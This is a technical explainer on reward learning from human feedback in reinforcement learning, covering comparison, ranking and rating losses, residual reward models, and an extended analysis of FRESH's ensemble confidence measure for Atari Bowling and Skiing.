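Later work tries to get more training data from each judgement. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts from a handful of recordings ranked from worst to best. A ranking of 12 recordings contains 66 pairs. The method cuts short clips from both recordings in a pair and labels the clip from the better recording as preferred, so each pair yields many training examples. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good game has dull stretches, but there are many of them. In the robot experiments, between 9 and 40 recordings supplied 5,000 training pairs. The loss is the same as Christiano and colleagues', but nobody has to answer questions while the agent trains. The resulting agents often scored more than twice as much as the best recording, on both Atari and simulated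 robots.

The loss can also be computed on a whole ranking of several clips, without splitting it into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model giving the feedback instead of a person. It handles rankings with the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best clip, then of the best remaining clip, and so on. If three clips have summed rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49 per cent. With two clips, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

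Comparisons have a limit that no choice of formula removes. If both clips are terrible, the person can only say which is less so. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore show one clip at a time and ask for a rating such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their model scales the summed reward of each clip to a value R̃ between 0 and 1 and divides that range into classes. The probability of class *i*, which runs from boundary *B*ᵢ to *B*ᵢ₊₁, is

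$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

where *k* sets how consistent the ratings are assumed to be. Take boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and *k* = 10. A clip with R̃ = 0.5 then has a 67 per cent chance of "neutral" and about 16 per cent for each of the others. The method places the boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there. If someone calls 20 clips out of 100 bad, the first boundary falls between the 20th and 21st lowest sums.

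In tests with synthetic ratings, learning from ratings beat learning from comparisons on two simulated walking robots, with five or six rating classes on one and only two or three on the other. People also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. This finding need not contradict Christiano and colleagues, who chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores, since choosing among a few named classes is easier than giving a numerical score.

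Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of that class's range, as if all "good" clips were equally good. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating. For example, if clips rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking so that the network can be trained on this loss.

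With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than White and colleagues' older rating method and three comparison methods on three tasks. It reached higher final returns than they did on four. Each method had the same number of labels, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. In a study with eight people, who gave 100 ratings per task, R4 again beat White and colleagues' method. The participants used 4 to 12 classes, which suits R4 because it does not need fixed boundaries.

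Other recent work combines these forms of feedback. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) fits ratings both as classes and as numbers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations as different kinds of choice a person makes. *Pref-GUIDE* turns live ratings into comparisons, trains a separate reward model for each person, and uses a vote among these models to decide which clip is better.

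Most of these tests involve simulated robots, but in *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used five Atari games. For each game, 15 people made 50 comparisons each, giving 750 labels. The agents scored about 257 in Breakout, 13,500 in Qbert and 3,500 in Seaquest. The Breakout and Seaquest scores are well above the comparison-only scores in the table, but the figures are not directly comparable because these agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded play and did not have to find good behaviour by themselves.

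### Correcting a hand-written reward

For many tasks somebody can write down a rough reward, and it seems wasteful to throw it away. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep it and learn only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

Here r⁰ is the rough reward, which may come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations, and r′ is a network that also receives the value of r⁰ as an input. Their sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training changes only r′. For a robot arm that has to press a button, r⁰ might be the negative distance between the hand and the button, which draws the arm toward the button before anyone has compared any clips.

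A residual model resembles reward shaping in that the agent receives a given reward plus a learned one, but here the comparisons define the task, whereas in FRESH the game's reward does. The comparisons can completely override the rough reward, r⁰. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of r⁰, so that it rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, agents trained on it alone learned nothing useful, but agents trained on the corrected reward still reached a 100 per cent success rate.

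With an ordinary rough reward, the method needed fewer labels than PEBBLE, a widely used comparison method. When Cao and colleagues cut the number of comparisons per round from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while the residual models with hand-written or language-model rewards stayed above 85 per cent. The residual model also learned faster in a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their answers may have been less noisy than unaided judgements.

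Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied rough rewards that teach the agent bad behaviour. In one of their tasks, self-driving cars earn reward for a high average speed on a motorway and learn to block the slip road so that nobody can merge. A network learns a correction to the rough reward from comparisons between runs, but many corrections would fit the same comparisons. If the rough reward gives 10 to a rejected run and 7 to the preferred one, the network can raise the 7 or lower the 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the 10, because most such failures come from giving some behaviour too much reward. Two extra terms in the loss keep the correction close to zero on preferred runs and on pairs that the rough reward already ranks correctly.

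They also choose the comparisons differently, comparing the agent's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. On four tasks with simulated preferences, their method matched or beat every alternative, including Cao and colleagues' residual model and learning a reward from scratch. The method scored lower and was less stable on all four tasks when the ordinary cross-entropy loss replaced their own, so adding a learned correction to a hand-written reward was not enough by itself.

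## How does FRESH add human judgements to the game's own reward?

In FRESH, a DQN agent receives the game's points, plus a small bonus whenever a feedback model trained on a person's labels rates its last step as good.

### Labelling recorded games

The person gave the first labels before the agent had learned anything. Xiao and colleagues recorded 100 games of random play and gave the person the highest-scoring ones first. Random play contains few good decisions, and the best games are the most likely to contain some. After 500 labels for Bowling, or 5,000 for Skiing, they first trained the feedback model, and the agent began to play with the bonus. The person labelled more recordings every 30 games. After every 300 new labels, they retrained the feedback model on all the labels collected so far.

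Xiao (2021), in *Reward Shaping in Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plots learning curves of about 175 games for Bowling and 1,400 for Skiing, enough for five further labelling sessions in Bowling and 46 in Skiing. Xiao and colleagues don't report the total number of labels or hours of work, so it is hard to compare the human effort with Deep TAMER's 15 minutes of human feedback.

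At any step, the person can label the action, the state it led to, or both. "Not sure" and "skip" responses are not used for training, but they save time. The person does not need to be an expert, but must be able to follow the game after an expert explains it. Each label applies to the step on the screen, so FRESH, unlike Deep TAMER, does not have to estimate which of the last few seconds the person was judging.

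An action label records whether the move was right in that situation, however good or bad the situation was. A state label records whether the situation is likely to lead to points. A skier far to the left of the next gate is in a bad state, but turning right is still a good action. Turning away from the gate when already lined up with it is a bad action in a good state.

### What a label costs the model

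For each action *a*ᵢ, the feedback model outputs a probability *f*^{aᵢ}(s) that this action is the best one in state *s*. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. If *h* is 1 for a "good" label on *a*ᵢ and 0 for a "bad" one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{action}} = -h\,\ln f^{a_i}(s) \;-\; (1-h)\,\ln \sum_{a\neq a_i} f^{a}(s)$$

Only one of the two loss terms applies to each label. If the model gives the chosen action a probability of 0.6, a "good" label produces a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A "bad" label produces a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, because the other actions share the remaining 0.4. If the probability were 0.95 instead, the loss for a "bad" label would be 3.0.

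A "bad" label marks one action as wrong without identifying the right one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to releasing the ball, 0.2 to moving up, and 0.1 each to moving down and doing nothing. A "bad" label on releasing the ball lowers that action's probability and raises the other three, and moving up gains most because it was ahead of the other two. The model can still find the best action by elimination if the person rejects enough of the alternatives on similar screens.

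Much of what the model learns has to come from ruling out actions, because there was only about one "good" label for every five "bad" ones. At that ratio, the first 500 labels for Bowling would include about 83 "good" ones. For a model that starts with all four actions equally likely, a "good" label gives a loss of 1.39 and a "bad" one only 0.29, so most of the labels are the less informative kind.

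For states, the model outputs a single probability *g*(s) that the state is good, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as for clip comparisons:

$$L_{\text{state}} = -h\,\ln g(s) \;-\; (1-h)\,\ln\bigl(1-g(s)\bigr)$$

Here a "bad" label is as informative as a "good" one, because there are only two possible answers.

### Is there always one best action?

The action probabilities add up to 1 because Xiao and colleagues assume that every state has exactly one best action, which leads to more total reward than any other. This is often untrue. In Bowling, for example, the joystick has no effect on a ball that the player has already steered. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their network around the observation that in many states the choice of action makes no difference to what happens next. In Enduro, steering left or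 right matters only when a collision is close. FRESH uses their network and settings for its agent, so the agent's design allows for states that the assumption of a single best action rules out.

Suppose the person calls two actions good equally often in the same state. The loss is smallest when the model gives each action 0.5, and the loss per label is then 0.69, however many labels there are. Whichever action the model scores slightly higher counts as the best and earns the bonus, and the other earns nothing. This is harmless if the choice makes no difference, but it could do damage where either action would work and a mixture would not. For example, a skier can pass a tree on either side, but a model that favours left on one frame and right on the next would reward skiing straight into it.

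Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues made the same assumption before FRESH, in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their method, Advise, learns from "right" and "wrong" labels on actions. They accept that several actions may be equally good, but assume that the teacher has only one in mind. To make this true in their experiments on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, they took 10 points off all but one of the best actions in each state. They had to list the best actions in every state by hand, and nobody has such a list for Bowling or Skiing.

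A different output layer avoids the problem. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends Advise to neural networks and gives each action its own probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so two good actions can both score 0.9. On a simulated robot arm, with a program as the teacher and no wrong labels, agents using the method did about 16 per cent better than DQN over the course of training, averaged over 100 random settings. Wei and colleagues did not test the separate outputs by themselves or compare their method with FRESH, so it is unknown how much the one-best-action assumption hurts FRESH. The assumption probably matters little in Bowling, where the person can answer "not sure" when the choice of action makes no difference.

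### One network with twenty heads

The feedback model receives the last four screens in greyscale, with the score blanked out. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the blanking, but without it, a network trained on a few hundred labels could learn to link certain digits with approval and ignore the lane. Scores in random play are nearly always low, so this shortcut would fail as soon as the agent improved.

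The first layers are convolutional. They slide small filters over the screen and can detect the same shape wherever it appears. They use the same layout as DQN, with 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3. These layers have about 78,000 weights, close to the size of Deep TAMER's encoder. Deep TAMER trained its encoder on unlabelled screens before the trainer gave any feedback, but FRESH has no such step, so these layers too have to learn from the labels.

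Twenty small output networks, or heads, share these layers. Ten predict the best action, and ten predict whether the state is good. Each head has three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. An action head ends in a softmax, a function that turns a set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A state head ends in a sigmoid, which maps a number to a value between 0 and 1. The model averages the ten heads of each kind to make its predictions, and it counts a state as good if the state heads' average is above 0.5.

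The design comes from Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), who split the end of a DQN into ten heads in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* so that the agent could explore more effectively. Because the heads share the early layers, the agent took less than 20 per cent longer to run than DQN, but the heads also differ less from one another than separate networks would.

FRESH needs the heads to differ because it uses their disagreement to measure confidence. They start from different random weights, and each learns from a different part of the labels. When a new label arrives, the program draws a *mask*, a list of ten zeros and ones with one entry for each head of the relevant kind, and stores it with the label. Throughout training, only the heads with a one learn from that label. Xiao and colleagues draw each entry independently, and mention a version called double-or-nothing, in which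 zeros and ones are equally likely. With 500 action labels, each action head would then learn from about 250, and any two heads would share about 125.

Osband and colleagues found that masks made little difference on Atari, and eventually trained every head on all the data. Their heads predict future reward, and each trains towards its own earlier estimates, so small initial differences between heads can grow. The heads in FRESH all fit the same fixed labels, so they lack this source of variety, and masks are likely to matter more there.

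### The shaped reward

At each step, the agent receives

$$r = r_e + \lambda_a r_a + \lambda_s r_s$$

Here *r*ₑ is the environment reward. The action bonus *r*ₐ is 1 if the agent took the action that the model rates best and the model's confidence is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus *r*ₛ is 1 if the model rates the new state as good with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. The weights λₐ and λₛ are 0.2 and 0.1 in both games.

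Suppose that the action heads, on average, give 0.6 to moving up and less to every other action. The agent moves up, and the state heads give the new screen 0.7. If confidence in both predictions is high enough, the agent receives 0.2 for the action and 0.1 for the screen, a total of 0.3, even though the game itself gives no reward. If the agent had moved down and the new screen still counted as good, it would have received only the 0.1.

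The bonus does not depend on how high the model's probability is, so a top action with a probability of 0.4 earns the same 0.2 as one with 0.95. The model also never subtracts reward, so an action rated terrible earns the same as one with an uncertain rating, and "bad" labels matter only if they change which action ranks highest. Other methods that add human feedback to a sparse reward do subtract from it. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder uses an observer's brain activity to estimate the probability that they saw the last action as a mistake. The extra reward is positive when this probability is below one half and negative when it is above. It sped up the agent's learning with nearly all the people tested.

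The agent learns from *r* exactly as it would from the game's own reward, using *double DQN*. Ordinary DQN builds its target from the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest estimate is often one that happens to be too high. If two actions are both worth 1 but the network puts them at 1.2 and 0.8, DQN uses 1.2. Double DQN lets the current network, with weights θ, choose the action, and takes its value from an older copy with weights θ⁻, which is less likely to be too high for the same action:

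$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\bigr)$$

If the chosen action in the next state has a value of 2 and γ is 0.99, the target for the step above is 0.3 + 1.98 = 2.28, compared with 1.98 without the bonus. The extra value then passes backwards to earlier steps, just as points do. In the published algorithm, the replay buffer stores the game's own reward, and the program uses the shaped reward instead when it updates the agent. Retraining the feedback model therefore also changes what the agent learns from old steps.

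### How large is the bonus?

Xiao and colleagues also clip the environment reward, as Mnih and colleagues did, so a Bowling turn that scores any number of points earns a reward of 1. With a bonus of 0.2 each, five approved actions earn the same reward as that turn.

In Skiing, clipping makes the entire penalty for missed gates no larger than the penalty for one step, so a FRESH agent must learn about gates almost entirely from the human labels. Xiao and colleagues keep the environment reward partly so that human mistakes do not limit the agent, but in Skiing that reward could correct only mistakes about speed.

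Choosing the weights is generally difficult. Griffith and colleagues tested a form of reward shaping in their two small games with rewards of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a "right" label. The best value was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger. FRESH works with the same weights in both of its games, and clipping probably helps by putting their rewards on a common scale. Xiao and colleagues kept the weights constant throughout training and found that this worked well, but report no comparison with other values.

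Griffith and colleagues propose using labels to choose actions directly instead of turning them into rewards, which would need tuning. In their method, Advise, the agent multiplies the probability that its own experience gives each action by the probability that the labels give it, then chooses in proportion to the results. If its experience gives two actions equal probability and the labels give them 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the first 80 per cent of the time. With a simulated teacher who labelled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 is an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible total reward. Reward shaping gained 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled only one action in ten, neither method helped in either game, and reward shaping made the Pac-Man agent clearly worse.

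*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the view that applying human feedback directly to the policy is often more effective than shaping the reward. The evidence from Griffith and colleagues only partly applies to FRESH, because their methods store labels in a table and learn nothing about unlabelled states, whereas FRESH depends on generalising from a few labels to many screens.

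### Labels on actions and labels on states

Xiao and colleagues tested in Bowling whether FRESH needs both action labels and state labels. They trained one feedback model on each kind and a third on both, all with the usual number of heads and the usual thresholds. To save human time, they reused the labels from their main experiment and trained each model once, before the agent started playing.

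The agents scored highest with both kinds of label. They scored slightly less on average with action labels alone, and took slightly longer to pass the human benchmark. They never reached a high score with state labels alone.

The way DQN chooses actions goes some way to explaining this. Wang and colleagues split the value of an action into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

*V* is the value of being in the state, and *A*, the *advantage*, is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour there. Since *V* is the same for every action, only *A* affects the choice of action. An action label is a rough judgement of *A*, and a state label is a rough judgement of *V*.

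State labels can still guide the agent indirectly, because different actions lead to different states. But one step of Bowling moves the player by only a few pixels, so the state heads will usually give the same output whether the agent has just moved up or down, and both actions then get the same bonus. The agent has to discover by trial which series of moves ends in an approved state, which is the credit assignment problem that human feedback was supposed to ease. Action labels avoid this problem. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also had the action heads play the game without DQN, by always taking the highest-rated action. The state heads can't be used this way, because nothing in the model predicts which state an action will lead to.

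A state bonus can also reward waiting. Suppose the person marks a screen as good when the bowler stands in the right place. An agent that stays there collects 0.1 at every step, which adds up to a value of 10 with γ at 0.99, while a turn that scores earns a clipped reward of only 1. Xiao and colleagues penalise standing still to offset such rewards, but an agent might escape the penalty by moving between approved screens. If the person labelled actions instead, the label on this screen would favour releasing the ball.

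The comparison was not quite even, because the person labelled actions throughout a recording but states only at some steps, so the state heads probably had less to learn from. Their bonus also has half the weight. More state labels or a larger λₛ might have narrowed the gap, but neither would remove the incentive to wait, and a larger λₛ would strengthen it. Xiao and colleagues ran this test only in Bowling. Skiing could turn out differently, because a skier lined up with the next gate is in a visibly better state than one who is not, and the slope keeps carrying the skier to new screens.

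## How can an ensemble of networks express confidence?

FRESH gives a bonus only when the feedback model is confident enough in its prediction. The model already outputs a probability for every action, but a network can assign a high probability to an answer without evidence for it. The simplest test of confidence, discarding any prediction whose highest probability is below, say, 0.8, could therefore let unsupported predictions through.

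### Why a high probability is not evidence of knowledge

The last layer of an action head calculates a score *z* for each action, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$f^{a_i}(s) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two actions, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring action a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995 per cent. The formula does not account for how many labels the scores are based on, and no output indicates that an input is unlike anything in the training data.

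The differences between scores also tend to grow as inputs move away from the training data. Layers like those in DQN use *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and every score changes linearly within each region. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a last region, where the gap between two scores usually widens in proportion to the distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the probability of one class arbitrarily close to 1, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in that last region. Discarding answers with a low probability therefore cannot catch these cases.

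The theorem does not apply directly to game screens, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, but high-confidence mistakes on unfamiliar images are well documented. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it twelve images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. When they repeated each prediction 100 times with small random changes to the network, the probability of a 5 in the middle images covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single prediction could have been close to 1 by chance.

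### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 0.5 that a screen is good can arise in two ways. The person may have judged hundreds of similar screens and called half of them good, or may have judged none. The first case is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from noise in the labels and remains however many labels the person adds. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. After thousands of tosses, an observer is nearly certain that the coin lands heads half the time, but still cannot predict the next toss.

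FRESH mainly needs to detect epistemic uncertainty, since its threshold is meant to catch predictions about situations the person has never judged. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that whether more data removes this uncertainty depends on where the data comes from, although textbooks define it as the kind that more data removes. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss fixes the correct label in one region of inputs, and all the training data comes from another region, where labels are random. No amount of that data reveals the toss, but a single label from the first region does. FRESH faces a milder version of this problem, since another thousand labels on random play would do little to improve predictions about a position that only a skilled bowler reaches. Xiao and colleagues therefore did well to keep collecting labels from the agent's own games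 as it improved.

### Agreement near the labels, disagreement far from them

An *ensemble* is a set of predictors trained for the same task. The idea behind using one as a measure of confidence is that training forces its members to agree where there are labels and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. It works in four steps:

1. Each network starts from different random weights, so before training the networks give different outputs for every screen.
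2. Training penalises errors on labelled screens only. There, all the networks move towards the same answers.
3. Similar screens produce similar outputs, so the agreement extends to the neighbourhood of the labels.
4. Far from any label, no penalty applies. The output there is a by-product of the starting weights and of the changes that fitted the labels, and it differs from one network to the next.

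*Bootstrapping* adds a second source of variety by training each member on a different random resample of the data. In the standard version, each resample is the same size as the original set and is drawn with repeats allowed. A large resample omits any given label with a probability of about 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, so with 500 different labels, each member trains on about 316 of them.

Resampling can make the members disagree most where there are no ratings, which is where confidence should be low. Suppose a person rates throws from heights 1, 2 and 3 at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. One member fits a straight line through the first two ratings, and another fits one through the last two. Both lines give 0.6 at height 2, but at height 10 the first gives 1.4 and the second gives −0.2.

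Resampling also makes agreement depend on the number of labels. Suppose each FRESH head has an even chance of training on any given label. If only one label covers some type of screen, about half the heads do not train on that label. If ten labels cover that type of screen, each head has about a one in a thousand chance of missing them all.

Researchers disagree about how much resampling contributes. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that random starting weights and a random order of the data were enough, and that resampling made the results worse because each member had less to learn from. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made several resampled copies of each dataset and trained several networks with different random seeds on each copy. Most of the disagreement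 between networks came from the seeds rather than the resampling. Osband and colleagues' multi-head DQN did well on Atari without resampling, but they found resampling essential in a small test with twenty noisy data points. FRESH's masks may therefore be more useful in Bowling, where it starts with 500 labels, than in Skiing, where it starts with 5,000.

Nothing guarantees that members will disagree far from the data. If every label in the set is "bad", then every resample contains only "bad" labels, and all the members may learn to call every screen bad, including screens unlike any in the set. In their paper on randomized priors, Osband and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent that has never received a reward, where the members may simply learn to predict zero everywhere. Their remedy gives each member a second network with random weights that never change:

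$$\text{prediction}_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

Training adjusts only *f*ₖ. Near the data, *f*ₖ learns to cancel out the random part *p*ₖ, so the members make similar predictions. Elsewhere, training doesn't make *f*ₖ cancel *p*ₖ, and the different random parts keep the members' predictions apart. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. FRESH doesn't add a random part and relies on its heads' starting weights and masks to keep their predictions apart.

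Young also shows that disagreement depends on how the networks are trained. When members fit a fixed dataset exactly, the variance of their predictions at a new point is proportional to the square of the scale of their starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance. A threshold on disagreement therefore has to be set by experiment, and a value that works for one network may be useless for another.

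### What each method costs and captures

Ensembles are one of several ways to get a spread of predictions. Another is a *Bayesian neural network*, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution and averages over possible networks, giving more influence to those that fit the data better. Calculating this average exactly is impractical for all but very small networks, so practical methods approximate it or replace it with something simpler.

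| Method | Cost compared with one network | What varies between predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of *M* networks | *M* times the weights, training and predictions | Starting weights of every layer, order of the data and, with bootstrapping, the data itself |
| Heads on shared layers | One set of shared layers plus a small network for each head | Starting weights of the heads and, with masks, the labels |
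| Monte Carlo dropout | Same weights, but several passes per prediction | Which units of a single trained network are active |
| Variational Bayesian network | About twice the weights and slower training | All the weights, within an assumed type of distribution |
| Bayesian last layer | One pass plus a matrix calculation | Weights of the last layer only |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five full networks as a default. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 per cent with five, but only to 18.7 per cent with ten. A small ensemble is less adequate for measuring disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that with *K* members the typical relative error in the estimated variance is

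$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

if the predictions follow a bell curve. That is 71 per cent for five members and 47 per cent for ten, as in FRESH. Two screens with the same underlying uncertainty can therefore get quite different confidence values.

To prevent overfitting, *dropout* switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on when the network makes predictions, repeat each prediction with different units switched off, and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. They prove that this approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. The method works unchanged on any network already trained with dropout, and about ten repetitions give a reasonable estimate.

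Xiao and colleagues preferred a bootstrap ensemble because it makes predictions faster. Its twenty heads share layers that run only once for each prediction. Speed matters in FRESH because it needs a prediction for every step the agent takes and every old step it draws from the replay buffer.

There are also doubts about whether dropout measures confidence. Its predictions all come from variations of one trained network, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. In the randomized priors paper, Osband and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, repeating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the spread of predictions unchanged. A feedback model with dropout could therefore express no more confidence after fifty identical labels than after one. Later versions lessen this problem by adjusting the dropout rate to the data.

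Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on letters. No digit is correct for a letter, so the probabilities should be spread across the digits. As the researchers added networks to the ensemble, its probabilities for letters spread out much faster than dropout's did with the same number of passes. Dropout still assigned nearly all the probability to a single digit for some letters.

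Bayesian last layers are common in reward models for language models, where training even five full networks takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such models, describes methods that treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain and calculate the spread of the reward directly. It also lists ensembles that save compute by having small heads share one pretrained network. In both approaches, all predictions for a given input use the same features, so the spread doesn't include uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones.

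Heads on shared layers also have this limitation, although in FRESH the shared layers learn along with the heads. Ten action heads start from ten sets of random weights, but the convolutional layers below them start from only one set. Jain and Bates found that random seeds were the larger source of disagreement, and sharing layers removes part of that source.

### FRESH treats action names as quantities

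To measure confidence in an action, FRESH takes the number of the action that each head rates best, calculates the standard deviation of these numbers across the heads, and subtracts it from 1:

$$c_a(s) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(p_j-\bar p\right)^2}$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the number of the action that head *j* rates best, *p̄* is the average of these numbers, and *K* is the number of action heads, normally ten. If all the heads choose the same action, the deviation is 0 and the confidence is 1. In the main experiments, the agent can earn the action bonus whenever the confidence is above 0.

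Xiao and colleagues do not say which number belongs to which action, so this Bowling example uses an assumed numbering: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for moving up, 2 for moving down and 3 for releasing the ball. If nine heads choose moving up and one chooses releasing the ball, the average is 1.2. The squared differences add up to 3.6, dividing by 9 gives 0.4, and the square root is 0.63, so the confidence is 0.37.

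Now suppose the heads split evenly between doing nothing and moving up. The confidence rises to 0.47, even though an even split is the most divided a vote between two actions can be. An even split between doing nothing and releasing the ball gives −0.58. The two scores differ only because the action numbers 0 and 3 are further apart than 0 and 1. Renumbering the actions therefore changes the confidence. The nine-to-one vote would score 0.68 if releasing the ball were 2 and moving down were 3.

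A standard deviation makes sense for quantities such as rewards, where 0.9 is further from 0.2 than 0.3 is. Reward models that use an ensemble, such as those in RewardUQ, take the standard deviation of the members' predicted rewards. A standard deviation doesn't make sense for action numbers because they are only labels, and no action lies between moving up and releasing the ball.

The fault affects which predictions earn a bonus. With the threshold at 0, an even split between doing nothing and moving up passes, but an eight-to-two vote for doing nothing over releasing the ball scores −0.26 and fails. In Skiing, which has three actions, the threshold blocks only three of the 66 ways ten heads can divide their votes. These are the five-five split and the two six-four splits between the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered actions, which all score 0 or less.

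The reported results suggest that the program did use action numbers, as in the paper's formula, so the formula is probably not a slip in the write-up. Xiao and colleagues state that this threshold kept about 97 per cent of the action predictions in Bowling. If the program had used the heads' probabilities instead, the threshold would have kept every prediction, because the standard deviation of ten numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.53.

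### The state measure must work differently

For states, Xiao and colleagues write only that they compute the confidence "similarly". The obvious reading is that each head outputs 1 for a good state or 0 for a bad one, and that the formula takes the standard deviation of these outputs. Because there are only two possible values, the numbering doesn't distort the result.

This reading does not fit the reported figures. In Bowling, allowing a deviation of up to 0.02 kept about 85 per cent of the state predictions, and allowing up to 0.2 kept about 97 per cent. If the deviation were computed from ones and zeros, it would be 0.32 when just one of ten heads differed from the rest. Both thresholds would then keep the same predictions, those on which all ten heads agree. The agents in the two tests did not see exactly the same screens, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

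The state measure was probably computed from the heads' probabilities. If half the heads give a screen 0.6 and half give it 0.7, the deviation is about 0.05, which meets the looser threshold but not the stricter one. All ten probabilities must be nearly equal to meet the stricter threshold. Since 85 per cent of predictions met it, most of the heads' outputs were probably very close to 0 or 1, which is plausible for networks trained on so few labels.

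A measure based on probabilities also has a limitation, because it reflects only disagreement between heads, not how uncertain each head is. If all ten heads give a screen a probability of 0.51, the deviation is 0 and the confidence is 1. FRESH then counts the screen as good and adds the full state bonus, even though every head rates the screen only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

### Measures that do not depend on the numbering

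The simplest repair for actions is the *vote share*, the fraction of heads that choose the most popular action. Another is the *entropy* of the votes, which also takes account of how the remaining votes are divided. If *v*ₐ is the fraction of heads that choose action *a*, the entropy is

$$H(v) = -\sum_a v_a \ln v_a$$

with actions that get no votes left out. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and ln 4, or about 1.39, for an equal split among four actions. The table compares both measures with the FRESH formula, using the same numbering as before.

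| Votes of ten heads | FRESH confidence | Vote share | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 up, 1 release | 0.37 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5 nothing, 5 up | 0.47 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5 nothing, 5 release | −0.58 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 8 nothing, 2 release | −0.26 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 3 nothing, 2 up, 2 down, 3 release | −0.27 | 30% | 1.37 |

Vote share and entropy both rank the nine-to-one vote highest in confidence, the eight-to-two vote second and the four-way split last. They give the two even splits the same value. FRESH gives the eight-to-two vote almost the same confidence as the four-way split.

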